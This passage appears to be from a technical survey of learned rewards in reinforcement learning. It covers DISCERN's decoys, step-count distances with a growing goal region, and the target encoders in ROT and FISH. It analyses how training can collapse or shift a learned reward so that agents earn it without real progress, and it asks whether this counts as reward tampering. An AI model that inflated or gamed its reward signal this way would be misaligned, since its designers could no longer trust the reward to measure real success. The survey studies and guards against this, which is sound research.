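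One baseline in the DISCERN experiments trains a discriminator to tell a pair of identical goal images from a pair containing the final state and the goal. The discriminator improves by finding differences between the final state and the goal, and the policy has to remove those differences to earn more reward. No component of DISCERN improves its objective by finding such differences. If the true goal were the only candidate, the reward learner would always be right, and an encoder with constant output would give both it and the policy a perfect score.

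The other candidates prevent this. For each episode, DISCERN draws K decoys, which are further observations from the goal buffer. The reward learner maximizes

log [ exp(β e(s_T)·e(g)) / ( exp(β e(s_T)·e(g)) + Σ exp(β e(s_T)·e(d_k)) ) ]

where the sum runs over the decoys d_k. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly a difference in similarity affects the probabilities, and DISCERN fixes it at K + 1. The loss improves when the final state's embedding moves toward the goal's and away from those of the decoys.

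The following calculation uses three decoys, so β = 4. In each row but the last, the agent's final state matches the goal perfectly.

| Embeddings | Similarity to goal | Similarity to decoys | Policy's reward | Log likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All coincide | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | −1.386 |
| Slightly apart | 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 1 | −1.102 |
| Well separated | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | −0.053 |
| Well separated, agent ends at a decoy | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | −4.053 |

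When all embeddings coincide, the policy receives the maximum reward of 1 whatever the agent does. But the reward learner can do no better than chance among four candidates, which gives it a score of log(1/4) = −1.386. Separating the embeddings raises that score to about −0.05 without changing the reward for a successful episode. The experiments used four decoys and β = 5, which give scores of −1.609 when the embeddings coincide and −0.027 when they are separated.

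If DISCERN had used the objective itself as the reward, a collapse of the embeddings would also have lowered the policy's reward. Warde-Farley and colleagues instead used the positive cosine, which lies between 0 and 1 and does not vary with the choice of decoys. This made the reward less noisy, but without decoys in the policy's reward, a collapse penalizes only the reward learner. That penalty is enough to protect ξ, because no other loss trains it.

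The decoys cannot protect h in the same way. If Q-learning made h give the same features for every image, ξ could not tell the images apart, and the stop-gradient would prevent the reward learner from correcting h. An untrained convolutional network usually gives different features for different images, so ξ can distinguish them at first. After that, the design relies on Q-learning to keep the features that the reward needs, and Warde-Farley and colleagues do not measure whether it does.

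Decoys also have to differ from the goal. If the agent stayed in one place for a long time, the buffer would fill with near-identical images, and giving them the same embedding would barely increase the reward learner's loss. DISCERN replaces buffer entries slowly, with a probability of 0.001 per step. A second version favours new observations that are far from the rest of the buffer in pixel space. Warde-Farley and colleagues found that this greatly increased the range of states in the buffer, especially early in training.

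### Training without decoys

Decoys make DISCERN's classification loss contrastive, which is one remedy for the constant solution of route (c). *CAPE* (2026) describes a trial without a contrastive loss in a system that predicts how actions change an embedding. The system instead learned to match a slowly moving target encoder, as several successful image models do, and its embeddings quickly collapsed. *CAPE* suggests that the predictor learned to ignore the action and output a nearly static embedding that matched the slow target. The paper gives no figures for this trial, and its encoder did not supply a reward, but the result suggests that a target encoder cannot always replace decoys.

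The effect of collapse also depends on whether the reward favors embeddings that are close together or far apart. Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, train embeddings with a similar contrastive loss but reward the agent when the embedding of its present state and action is far from that of a future state. Collapse would reduce this reward to zero, its lowest possible value, whereas it would maximize the reward in DISCERN.

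### Relabelled goals and the untrained policy

DISCERN's decoys help little while the policy is untrained, because the agent's final state is then almost unrelated to its goal. Suppose an untrained agent ends at one of the four candidate states at random. Well-separated embeddings would give the reward learner a score of −0.053 a quarter of the time and −4.053 otherwise, an average of −3.05. A collapsed embedding would give it −1.386. No classifier can beat chance when the final state is unrelated to the goal, so a collapsed embedding is the best solution to the loss at this stage.

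DISCERN uses goal relabelling, also called hindsight experience replay, to give the reward learner matching pairs of images even if the policy has learned nothing yet. In 25% of episodes, it replaces the goal with an image drawn at random from the last three frames and sets the reward to 1. These episodes also teach the policy that being in a state counts as having reached it.

In the same simplified setting, relabelling a quarter of the episodes raises the share of matching pairs from 25% to about 44%. If every two different candidates have the same similarity, the classification loss is lowest when that similarity is about 0.79 at this match rate, and about 0.18 when 90% of pairs match. As the policy improves, the loss therefore spreads the embeddings further apart, which increases the difference in reward between reaching a goal and missing it. This calculation ignores the limits of a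 real network, but it shows how the policy and the reward learner can improve together from a poor start.

Relabelling also pulls together the embeddings of nearby moments. For example, if the final frame and the relabelled goal are two steps apart and have a similarity of 0.8, while the three decoys have a similarity of 0, the log likelihood is −0.115. Raising the similarity between the frame and the goal to 1 improves the log likelihood to −0.053. Over many episodes, this makes the embedding change smoothly over time, so a near miss can earn partial reward. Without decoys, the same pull would merge neighbouring states until every state had the same embedding.

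Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) warn of a similar danger in GenDa, their agent in *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*. Each skill GenDa learns corresponds to a direction in the embedding space. To train the encoder, GenDa relabels each stored episode with the direction its embedding moved, as measured by a target encoder. Every episode then roughly matches its label, and Park and colleagues warn that the encoder could satisfy the objective by mapping all states to a narrow region. The objective favours long movements, so mapping all states to a single point would lower its value, but sending every episode in the same direction would not.

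GenDa therefore adds a term that pushes the directions of different episodes apart, so the other episodes in a batch work like decoys. Park and colleagues varied the weight of this term from 0.1 to 4. With image input, a simulated humanoid visited an average of 123 to 127 distinct patches of ground at the three weights they tried. The exact weight evidently mattered little there, but the comparison omits a weight of zero, so it does not show how much the term was needed.

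### Results on three sets of tasks

On the Atari games *Seaquest* and *Montezuma's Revenge*, Warde-Farley and colleagues counted a goal as achieved if the final position of the player's submarine or character differed from its position in the goal image by at most 10% of the playable area, both horizontally and vertically. DISCERN achieved a large share of goals in both games, and none of the baselines did so reliably. In *Seaquest*, it matched the submarine's position and ignored the fish, which the player cannot control.

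Two ablations changed the rate of relabelling:

| Share of episodes relabelled | *Seaquest* goals achieved | *Montezuma's Revenge* goals achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12% | 11.4% |
| 0% | 11.4% | 8% |

When every episode was relabelled, the agent did about as well as one that acts at random. A complete collapse would probably affect the policy in a similar way, because in both cases every episode ends with a reward of 1, so the critic can predict the return without learning which actions lead to which goals.

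The run without relabelling kept the decoys and the learned reward but still failed, which fits the calculation for an untrained policy. The cause is still unclear because the run removed relabelled goals from the training of both the policy and the reward learner. In a related method, Choi and colleagues relabelled goals only for the policy, and the classifier's accuracy for a simulated humanoid with 1,000 possible skills rose from 10% to 76%. Relabelling can therefore help a great deal even if the reward learner isn't trained on the new goals.

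Warde-Farley and colleagues did not ablate the stop-gradient or vary the number of decoys. The closest comparison is a baseline that trains ξ as an autoencoder, with a decoder that reconstructs h(s) from the embedding. It uses the same policy network and relabelling as DISCERN but no decoys. Warde-Farley and colleagues suggest that this baseline did poorly on Atari because its objective, like those of the other baselines, depends too much on visual similarity. The poor results do not show that its embedding collapsed, since reconstruction also discourages a constant embedding.

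The evaluation on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated physical tasks, used 100 goal images per task, with 20 attempts at each. DISCERN beat the baselines on several of the six plotted tasks, but not all. On a seventh task, involving a robot manipulator, no method achieved more than a negligible share of goals.

In cartpole, where a cart moves along a track with a pole hinged to it, DISCERN reliably matched the cart's position in the goal image but not the pole's angle. The autoencoder baseline matched both when the goal image showed the pole hanging down, and neither when it showed the pole pointing up. DISCERN's loss only requires the final state to identify the goal among five candidates, and the cart's position is often enough for that. States with the same cart position but different pole angles can therefore have similar embeddings without increasing the loss much. This partial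 merging helps when the ignored detail is a fish that the agent cannot control, but it is a drawback if the user wants the pole upright.

DISCERN had a similar limit in DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D environments that the agent sees in first person. On the watermaze level, it learned to bring the wall and horizon to roughly the same place in its view as in the goal image, but not to reach the location and viewpoint from which the image was taken.

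## Learned step-count distances: goal regions that grow during training

DISCERN's reward measured resemblance to a goal image, whereas a step-count distance measures how many steps the agent needs to get from one state to another. Two states that look different are close if the agent can move between them in a few steps, and two states separated by a long wall are far apart even if the straight line between them is short. In *Self-supervised Learning of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Venkattaramanujam, Doan and colleagues (2019) trained such a distance alongside a policy and found that the region counted as the goal grew as the policy improved, which they called the "expanding ε-sphere".

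They define the distance between two states as the average number of steps between them in the policy's own trajectories, using only trajectories that visit both:

d(s_i, s_j) = E[ |t(s_i) − t(s_j)| ]

Here t(s) is the time step at which the trajectory visits s. An encoder e learns to reproduce these step counts by minimizing

(‖e(s_i) − e(s_j)‖ − d(s_i, s_j))²

In their control experiments, the embedding has 20 coordinates, and the distance between two states is the sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates. This loss needs no decoys because a constant encoder would wrongly predict a distance of 0 between states that are some steps apart.

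The agent receives a reward of 0 until the learned distance to the goal falls below a threshold ε. It then receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. The ε-sphere is the set of states whose learned distance to the goal is below ε.

Venkattaramanujam and colleagues tested the method in three simulated environments. In Point Mass, a ball moves through a room shaped like a figure eight. In Free Ant, a four-legged robot walks around a rectangular room, and in Maze Ant it walks through a U-shaped maze. They set ε to 20 steps for the ball and 60 for the robot. They first trained the encoder on 100,000 samples from an untrained policy, then trained it again after every policy update.

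### Why the goal region grows

As the policy learns shorter routes, the encoder trains on trajectories that take fewer steps between the same states, so its predicted distances fall. The threshold stays at 60 steps, so the goal region grows to include states that were previously too far away.

The following arithmetic uses the robot's threshold of 60 steps and a goal 20 metres from the start. It assumes that the agent moves at the same speed everywhere and that the encoder predicts step counts perfectly.

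| Steps per metre | Predicted distance at the start | Radius of the goal region | Steps until success | Steps until success if the radius stayed at 3 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 3 m | 340 | 340 |
| 10 | 200 | 6 m | 140 | 170 |
| 5 | 100 | 12 m | 40 | 85 |
| 2 | 40 | 30 m | 0 | 34 |

The last column shows the real improvement, a tenfold gain in speed. The rest of the gain comes from the growing goal region. In the last row, the start lies inside the region, so the agent succeeds without moving.

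Unlike a collapse of the encoder, the growth of the goal region has a limit. No policy can make a journey in fewer steps than the shortest route requires, so the distances stop shrinking once the policy is optimal. The encoder also keeps different states apart and may predict step counts accurately throughout training, in which case its loss would not reveal the problem. The goal region grows because a fixed threshold is applied to a distance that depends on the agent's skill.

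An episode ends as soon as the agent enters the ε-sphere, so a larger sphere leaves a longer final stretch to that goal unpractised. The encoder can still learn about this stretch from episodes where the agent crosses it on the way to other goals. It may then predict a short distance based on a skill the agent has learned only for those other goals.

Venkattaramanujam and colleagues showed the growth with heat maps of Maze Ant, where the goals were x and y positions. They plotted the predicted distance between a reference state near the robot's starting point and every other position as training progressed. When the encoder trained on the policy's own trajectories, positions far away in a straight line came to have small predicted distances. The region of small distances included a thin band along the best route around the corner. They did not report a figure for how much the region grew.

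That band may get its shape partly because the distance ignores the direction of travel. Every episode begins at the same place, so trajectories mostly lead away from a reference state near the start. If the agent travels outward quickly, the predicted distance back also falls, even if the agent has never practised the return.

A stop-gradient would not prevent this growth, because no gradient runs from the RL loss into the encoder. The policy influences the distance through the data it supplies, as in route (d). A target encoder would only delay the growth, because it would eventually copy the smaller distances. Whether the policy's influence counts as reward tampering is less clear than in a collapse, because the agent gains it by getting better at travelling.

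### Training the distance on random steps

One remedy is to lower ε for each goal as the policy improves. In the example above, keeping the radius at 3 metres would mean lowering ε from 60 steps to 6. But the designer would need to know how quickly the agent was improving near each goal, which is difficult if the learned distance is the only measure available.

Venkattaramanujam and colleagues preferred to change the encoder's training data. After the agent reaches its goal, it takes random actions for a fixed number of steps, and the encoder trains only on those steps. A random policy does not improve, so the average number of random steps between two places stays roughly the same. In the Maze Ant heat maps, the region of small distances stayed concentrated around the reference state and grew much less.

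The random steps still begin wherever the trained policy stops. A better policy therefore changes which places appear in the encoder's training data, but does not make random travel between them any faster.

The repair requires extra steps in the environment, which the policy update does not use. Venkattaramanujam and colleagues partly offset this by also using the states visited during those steps as practice goals. These goals are always reachable, whereas GoalGAN, an earlier method that generates goals with a neural network, can produce unreachable ones. With Euclidean distance as the success test, the two methods performed about equally well in both ant environments.

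The repair did not improve the agent's measured ability to reach goals. Venkattaramanujam and colleagues scored each agent by its average probability of reaching goals spread across the environment. They judged success by Euclidean distance, so a growing ε-sphere could not inflate the score. In the 2019 version, the distance trained on the policy's own data did at least as well as the one trained on random steps in every experiment, and often significantly better. The 2020 revision reports similar performance for the two.

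The original distance achieved this with a threshold, ε, that Venkattaramanujam and colleagues had selected using the random-step version. They used the same value for both versions and did not lower it during training, so the growth of the goal region evidently did little harm in these environments. They still recommend random steps because a fixed threshold is then easier to set, particularly if the learned distance must also be used to evaluate the agent's final performance.

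Mezghani, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2022), in *Walk the Random Walk*, also trained a distance only on random steps taken after each episode. In earlier agents, the distance and the policy depended on each other, and the paper calls this a "possible flaw". Its network learns to classify whether two states are within a set number of steps of each other on the same random walk. The reward comes from the network's score before the final squashing function.

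That score worked poorly over long distances. In a four-room maze, an agent trained on it did significantly worse than one rewarded with the true Euclidean distance, and could not reach goals in the fourth room. Following the reward, it ran into the wall between the first and fourth rooms instead of going through the rooms in order. Mezghani and colleagues closed most of the performance gap by linking remembered states that the network scored as close and using the length of the shortest path between states as the distance. In a simulated task where a robot arm pushes a puck, the direct score worked slightly better than the path length.

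A random walk gives little information about distant places because it rarely gets far. If each step has length 1 and a random direction, the typical distance from the start after 100 steps is only about 10. Random data can therefore keep a local success test stable while giving the network little basis for estimating longer distances. None of the agents in the maze comparison learned its distance from the trained policy's own steps, so the comparison does not measure what Mezghani and colleagues gained by learning the distance separately from the policy.

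### Dynamical Distance Learning

Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, intended the learned distance to change with the policy. Their method, DDL, first fits a network to the number of steps the current policy took between pairs of states in the same episode. It then trains the policy with the negative of the predicted distance as the reward at every step, and alternates between the two.

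DDL does not count an episode as a success, or end it, when the learned distance falls below a threshold. If every distance halves, every reward moves closer to zero, but a state nearer the goal still earns more than one farther away, so the agent still has a reason to go all the way to the goal.

Hartikainen and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic environment, an optimal policy for this reward never takes longer to reach the goal than the policy that supplied the distances. If the step counts stop changing between rounds, the policy takes the shortest path. Falling distances are therefore a sign of progress in DDL. The proof assumes that the distances are exact and that each policy reaches the optimum before the distance changes. The working algorithm meets neither condition because it alternates between short updates of two neural networks.

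The distance still ignores failed attempts, because it counts steps only between states that the agent actually reached. Hartikainen and colleagues give an example with two routes to a goal. One takes two steps but succeeds only with probability p, and the other takes three steps and always succeeds. The shortest learned distance is 2 whatever the value of p, so an agent that minimized only this distance would always choose the risky route. DDL instead adds the distances along the whole trajectory, so a failure that leaves the agent far from the goal lowers its return.

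The distance used by Venkattaramanujam and colleagues also omits trajectories that don't visit both states. In principle, a state could therefore lie inside the ε-sphere because the agent once travelled quickly from there to the goal, even if it usually failed to reach the goal from that state.

DDL's distance must reflect the current policy, so the network trains on only the most recent 10,000 to 100,000 steps, depending on the task. Hartikainen and colleagues list this need for fresh data as one of the method's main limitations because it prevents the distance network from learning from previously collected experience. The agent also acts randomly for the last tenth of each episode, to explore around the goal rather than to keep the distance stable.

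Hartikainen and colleagues trained a physical robotic hand with nine joints to turn a valve by 180 degrees, using camera images. Training took eight hours, and a person chose the goal ten times from images of recent outcomes. The researchers measured the valve's final angle, so shrinking learned distances could not alone explain the result. The hand did about as well as one trained with a carefully designed reward based on the true state.

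In a simulated version of the valve task, an agent that greedily minimized the learned distance failed, as did one that learned the distance by a method similar to Q-learning instead of fitting observed step counts. Hartikainen and colleagues say they do not fully understand why adding up the distances helped in their simulations, where the same action always has the same result and the risky-route problem does not arise.

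### Later evidence and other uses of the distance

*Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2025) found a similar dependence on the policy. It trained a network to estimate whether two states lie within n steps of each other, using data from different policies in a world of four connected rooms. With n = 25, the network classified a smaller region as close when it was trained on data from a random policy than when it was trained on data from an optimal one. With n = 5, the difference was negligible.

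A short threshold should limit how much a better policy can enlarge the region, even without random data. After 5 steps of length 1, a random walker is typically about 2.2 units from its start, while an agent that walks straight is 5 units away. After 25 steps, the distances are about 5 and 25 units.

Zhang and colleagues also used heat maps for this comparison. In two navigation tasks, agents trained with n = 5 and n = 25 had almost identical learning curves, so the larger region did no visible harm. Their agent uses the estimated closeness as a training target for its actions, and episodes do not end when that estimate crosses a threshold.

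Shrinking distances have a different effect when they are used to choose goals. In *Automatic Goal Generation Using Dynamical Distance Learning*, Prakash, Mohsenin and colleagues (2021) retrained a DDL-style distance on the latest 100,000 steps and picked practice goals from the states predicted to be farthest from the start. As the agent learns to reach a state faster, that state stops being among the farthest and the agent moves on to harder goals. The method does not use the learned distance to judge success, so shrinking distances cannot create false successes.

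The same growth can also reduce reward. In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) gave an agent a bonus for observations that a network classified as more than a few steps from anything in the agent's memory. They trained the network on data from either random actions or the current policy. If a better policy made more states seem close, the agent would earn a smaller bonus.

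Step-count rewards remain in use. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) describes LEXA, Mendonca and colleagues' agent, which divides its predicted step counts by a fixed horizon. This scaling keeps the numbers in a convenient range but does not stop them from falling as the policy improves.

A designer can also choose a distance that does not depend on the current policy. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025) distinguishes the number of steps under the policy that collected the data from the number under the best possible policy. Methods that fit observed step counts usually estimate the number under the data-collecting policy, yet they often outperform methods that use Q-learning to estimate the number under the best policy. In *Learning the Minimum Action Distance*, Steccanella, Evans and colleagues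 (2025) use recorded trajectories to learn the smallest number of actions needed to get from one state to another. This minimum does not depend on the policy, although a better policy can still lower the estimate by revealing a shorter route.

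## ROT: rewards from a lagged copy of the agent's encoder

In Regularized Optimal Transport (ROT), a method for imitating demonstrations, the reward can change because training the agent updates the encoder used to compute it. A step-count distance, by comparison, changes when the policy supplies different data. To slow the change in ROT's reward, *Watch and Match* (Haldar, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) computes rewards with a target encoder, which is a lagged copy of the agent's encoder.

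ROT has two phases. In the first, behaviour cloning, an encoder and an actor learn to reproduce the expert's actions from the demonstration images. In the second, the agent practises on its own, and its only reward comes from matching its images to a demonstration. The demonstration takes the place of a single goal image, so training can move a whole sequence of goal embeddings.

### Matching a rollout to a demonstration

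At the end of each episode, ROT compares every frame the agent saw with every frame of the demonstration. The cost C of pairing two frames is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. If both sequences have T frames, each of the agent's frames holds a mass of 1/T and each demonstration frame has room for 1/T. Optimal transport finds the plan μ* that moves all the mass at the lowest total cost. The reward for the agent's frame o_t is the negative cost of moving its share:

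r(o_t) = −Σ C_{t,t′} · μ*_{t,t′}, summed over t′ = 1 to T

ROT uses the Sinkhorn algorithm, a fast approximation that spreads the mass a little more evenly than the optimal plan, but the example below uses the optimal plan itself. The embeddings of three demonstration frames point at 0°, 45° and 90°, and those of the agent's three frames point at 0°, 30° and 60°.

| Agent's frame | Cost to 0° | Cost to 45° | Cost to 90° | Match | Reward |
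|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0.293 | 1 | 0° | 0 |
| 30° | 0.134 | 0.034 | 0.5 | 45° | −0.011 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.034 | 0.134 | 90° | −0.045 |

The frame at 60° is closer to 45° than to 90°, but it is matched to 90° because the frame at 30° is already matched to 45°. This limit on how much can be matched to each demonstration frame stops an agent from scoring well by lingering at one point of the demonstration. An agent whose three frames all stayed at 0° would earn a total of −0.431, compared with −0.056 for the agent in the table. Without the limit, the stationary agent could match all its frames to the first demonstration frame and earn 0, the maximum.

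The limit does not prevent changes in the encoder from raising the reward. If training halved every angle, the first agent's total would rise from −0.056 to −0.014 and the stationary agent's from −0.431 to −0.123, even though neither agent behaved differently. If every embedding pointed the same way, all the angles would be 0 and every frame would earn a reward of 0. DISCERN's decoys discourage such an encoder because they appear in the loss that trains it, but ROT's matching does not because it is only used to compute the reward.

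### Which losses train the reward's features

ROT computes each episode's rewards when the episode ends and stores them as plain numbers, so the RL loss cannot send gradients through the reward into the encoder. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, also block gradients through the reward, but their reward comes from a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's. They pass the reward to the critic as a detached number because, they explain, gradients from the critic would interfere with the discriminator's own training.

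ROT's encoder can still change through route (b), shared layers. ROT builds on DrQ-v2, an agent that learns control from images. In DrQ-v2 and its predecessors, SAC-AE and DrQ, the actor and critic share one image encoder. The critic loss trains this encoder, and a stop-gradient keeps the actor loss from updating it.

A small example shows one reason for this arrangement. Suppose the critic's estimate is Q(h, a) = h − (a − 1)², where h is a one-dimensional embedding and a is the action. The best action is 1 for every h. If the actor loss, −Q, also trained the encoder, it would keep increasing h even after the actor had found the best action. The loss would fall without improving behaviour, much as it does when it can train the encoder that defines a distance reward. The critic loss is safer because it compares the estimate with a target that includes the reward received. If an inflated h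 makes the estimate too high, training corrects it.

That argument is a derivation, and published evidence on related questions supports it only indirectly. *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images*, which introduced SAC-AE, notes that adding an image-reconstruction loss to an agent that learns from stored experience often makes training unstable. This suggests that it matters which gradients reach the encoder, but the evidence concerns the reconstruction loss, not the actor loss. *Off-policy Imitation Learning from Visual Inputs* (2021) describes an imitation agent with its own scheme for routing gradients into the encoder, also to stabilize training.

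The critic loss is a weaker safeguard against collapse in ROT than in DrQ-v2. It trains the encoder, and ROT computes rewards with a lagged copy of that encoder, so a change in the embeddings eventually changes the critic's targets. DrQ-v2 avoids this because its rewards come from the environment, which the encoder cannot affect.

The appendix to *Watch and Match* only partly specifies which losses train the features used for the reward. For image tasks, these features come from DrQ-v2's encoder followed by a "trunk", a one-layer network. During behaviour cloning, the cloning loss trains the encoder and the actor. The appendix does not specify which loss trains the encoder or the trunk during the practice phase, but it describes the feature network as part of the policy and uses the same symbol for the weights of both. Together with the DrQ-v2 arrangement, this suggests that the critic loss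 trains the encoder and the actor loss trains the trunk.

If so, part of the actor loss opposes collapse. ROT trains the actor to raise the critic's estimate, but it also uses a cloning loss to keep the actor's actions close to the expert's. If the trunk gave every frame the same features, the actor would have to choose the same action everywhere, which would raise the cloning loss.

This protection can fade during training. ROT sets the weight of the cloning loss according to how often the critic assigns a higher value to the pretrained policy's action than to the current policy's. The weight is zero once the current policy's action has the higher value in every sampled state.

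### A copy that refreshes every 20,000 steps

Haldar and colleagues say they use a target encoder because reward drift makes training unstable. They do not mention collapse.

The main text of the ROT paper describes the copy as a moving average that shifts slightly toward the current encoder at each update. But according to the appendix, ROT copies all the current weights every 20,000 environment steps. The published settings include that interval but no averaging rate for the encoder, so the periodic version seems more likely.

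With periodic copies, the same frames earn the same rewards until the next refresh. The longest simulated runs lasted 2 million steps, enough for about 100 refreshes. An hour of practice on a real robot arm was only about 6,000 steps, so if the robot runs used the published interval, the copy never refreshed and every reward came from the encoder trained by behaviour cloning.

ROT succeeded in 90.1% of trials across 14 tasks on that arm, compared with 36.1% for behaviour cloning alone. The reward was therefore informative, but the result may not show anything about how well a lagged copy controls drift. The simulated tasks provide a longer test. ROT took 1.1 million steps to reach 90% of the expert's performance at pushing an object, by which time the copy would have refreshed about 55 times. An early, complete collapse would probably have kept ROT from reaching that level, although the cloning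 loss could have accounted for some of the learning.

The ablations in *Watch and Match* change the cloning weight, the pretraining and the type of reward. None removes the target encoder or changes its refresh interval, so the paper does not measure how much the lagged copy helps. ROT takes the idea of a target encoder from *Imitation Learning from Pixel Observations for Continuous Control* (Cohen, Amos and colleagues, 2021), which studies both adversarial and optimal-transport rewards. Its abstract mentions an evaluation of the main design choices but gives no result for the target encoder.

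In *Watch and Match*, Haldar and colleagues prefer optimal transport to a discriminator partly because a discriminator's reward drifts as the discriminator learns. A version of ROT with a discriminator reward succeeded in only 14.6% of the robot trials. They attribute this to slow learning early in training. That version replaced the whole reward, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from drift.

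ROT's replay buffer also keeps old rewards. It holds 150,000 transitions, spanning at least seven refreshes in a long run, so the critic can train on rewards from several versions of the encoder at once, as in HLPS. Blondé and colleagues avoid this by recomputing each reward with the latest discriminator whenever the agent samples a transition.

They also tested two methods that rescale returns using running statistics. Neither improved learning, and both made it significantly worse on two simulated locomotion tasks. They attribute this to the statistics still reflecting outdated rewards when the critic needed to adapt quickly. If this is right, a longer lag also has a drawback, since it makes the reward steadier but more out of date.

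### How long a lag delays a collapse

A target encoder follows the encoder it copies, so it cannot prevent a collapse that continues for long enough. Suppose training shrinks all distances in the current encoder by 1% at every step, while a moving-average copy moves 1% of the way toward the current encoder. If both start at scale 1, then after n steps the current encoder's scale is 0.99ⁿ and the copy's is 0.99ⁿ · (1 + n/99).

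| Steps | Current encoder | Target encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 37% | 74% |
| 200 | 13% | 40% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.05% |

At step 500, the copy's distances are six times as large as the current encoder's, but they have shrunk to 4% of their original size. The lag delayed this shrinkage by about 180 steps compared with the current encoder. Even if the current encoder collapsed completely at the first step, the copy's distances would take only about 320 steps to fall to 4%.

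This calculation applies to a reward based on Euclidean distance. ROT's cosine cost does not change when all the vectors shrink uniformly, but it falls when the angles between them narrow. For small angles, the cost falls faster than the angle because it is roughly proportional to the angle's square. Shrinking an angle to 4% of its original size reduces the cost to about 0.16% of its original value.

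Periodic copying instead keeps the reward function constant between refreshes and changes it abruptly at each one. If the current encoder's distances halved every 20,000 steps and the copy were refreshed at the same interval, the copy's distances would be about 0.1% of their original size after ten refreshes. If the encoder collapsed quickly between two refreshes, the collapse would affect the reward all at once at the next refresh.

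The lag slows the feedback loop that shared layers can create, because a change in the encoder does not immediately affect the reward. A short training run can end before the change reaches the reward, as may have happened on the robot arm. In a long run, something else has to keep the embeddings distinct.

### FISH and the frozen encoder

Never refreshing the copy removes drift. *Teach a Robot to FISH* (Haldar, Pari and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach with FISH, a successor to ROT that learns from at most a minute of demonstrations and twenty minutes of practice. FISH keeps ROT's matching reward. It trains an encoder by behaviour cloning and then freezes it, so the actor and critic losses can't change it.

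FISH also uses a fixed base policy, which proposes an action based on the demonstrations, and a residual policy, which learns a correction to add to that action. Across nine tasks on three robots, FISH succeeded in an average of 93% of trials.

The paper again gives reward drift as the reason for freezing the encoder, and this time it includes an ablation. With a frozen encoder, the robots flipped a bagel in nine of ten trials and picked up a dollar bill in eight of ten. When the encoder kept training, they still flipped the bagel in nine trials, but the robot hand never picked up the bill.

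The cause of that failure is uncertain because the residual policy and the critic take their input from the same encoder, so training it changes their inputs as well as the reward. The base policy is a less likely cause. For the dollar bill, it replays the demonstrated actions without using the encoder. For the bagel, it looks up similar demonstration frames in the embedding space, so a changing encoder could have disrupted the base policy too, but training the encoder did no harm in that task. An experiment that froze only the reward's copy of the encoder would separate these effects, but Haldar and colleagues do not report one.

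Even a frozen encoder can give a poor reward. On bagel flipping, policies trained with three encoders from large outside datasets succeeded 0%, 0% and 30% of the time, compared with 90% for the encoder trained on the demonstrations. These tests also changed the policies' input, so the reward may not be the only reason for the gap.

Both papers describe another failure that freezing the encoder cannot fix. ROT's success rate dropped on its hardest peg task, where the camera image barely shows whether the peg is inside the box or behind it. FISH has the same difficulty with a keyhole that fills a tiny part of the image. If images of success and failure have nearly the same embedding from the start, they earn nearly the same reward.

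### Encoder handling in 2026

More recent imitation methods separate the encoder from the RL loss for various reasons. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) trains a teacher policy that observes more than the student that will later replace it. In a navigation task, for example, the teacher observes all the neighbouring cells, while the student observes only the three in front of it. Two encoders map the teacher's and the student's observations into a common space, and one policy acts on the result.

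RAIL first updates the encoders with the policy fixed, then updates the policy with the encoders fixed, so no RL gradient reaches the encoders. Mammadov and colleagues explain that such a gradient would lead the teacher's encoder to include useful information that the student cannot recover. This problem differs from collapse, which would remove information from the embedding. RAIL's reward comes from the task, so changes in the encoders cannot alter it.

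One of RAIL's losses could still produce a constant encoder through route (c). The loss maximizes the cosine similarity between the teacher's and the student's embeddings of the same state, and an encoder that gives every state the same embedding reaches that maximum. A contrastive loss, like Hu's, penalizes such an encoder.

RAIL also limits drift, but it penalizes changes in the policy's outputs, compared with those from a frozen copy of the encoders, whereas HESS penalizes movement of the embeddings themselves. RAIL's embeddings can therefore move in directions that don't affect the policy's outputs. This suits RAIL, where only the policy uses the embeddings, but it would not keep a latent-distance reward stable. Mammadov and colleagues also cite an earlier adversarial method by Giammarino and colleagues that failed when the encoder received no policy gradients. They take this as a sign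 that blocking the gradients is not enough without the other losses.

*Flow-Matched Motion Priors* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and has no trainable encoder in its reward. It teaches a simulated humanoid robot to walk by matching its recent motion to a recorded human walk. A fixed formula turns poses and velocities into features, so no loss can move two motions closer together in the feature space. *Imitation Learning from Observation through Optimal Transport* (Chang, Fujimoto and colleagues) likewise shows that a transport reward can work without any learned model. Both methods avoid collapse most easily when the agent has measurements of its state, since raw images usually need an encoder.

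The humanoid's reward still changes during training. After each batch of practice, Zou and colleagues fit a reward network to the optimal-transport match between the robot's latest motion and the recording, then hold the network fixed while the policy learns from that batch. They change the reward deliberately, because the best direction for improvement depends on how the robot currently moves.

Their reward formula also reduces the benefit of inflated scores. With S for the network's score, m for the median score in the batch, q for the spread of the middle half of the scores and σ for a function that squashes its input to between 0 and 1, the reward is

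r = 2σ((S − m) / q)

A small minimum value for q prevents division by zero. Adding the same amount to every score does not change the rewards, because the median rises by that amount too. If the network gave every motion the same score, every reward would be 1, halfway between the limits of 0 and 2. In ROT, identical embeddings would earn the maximum reward.

Zou and colleagues measured progress by walking speed and falls, which a faulty reward could not inflate. The robot walked forward at 0.727 metres per second when its episodes began in poses from the recording, and at 0.338 when they began in a fixed standing pose. They did only one training run per condition and did not compare the fixed features with a learned encoder.

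## Successor features: collapse measured and repaired

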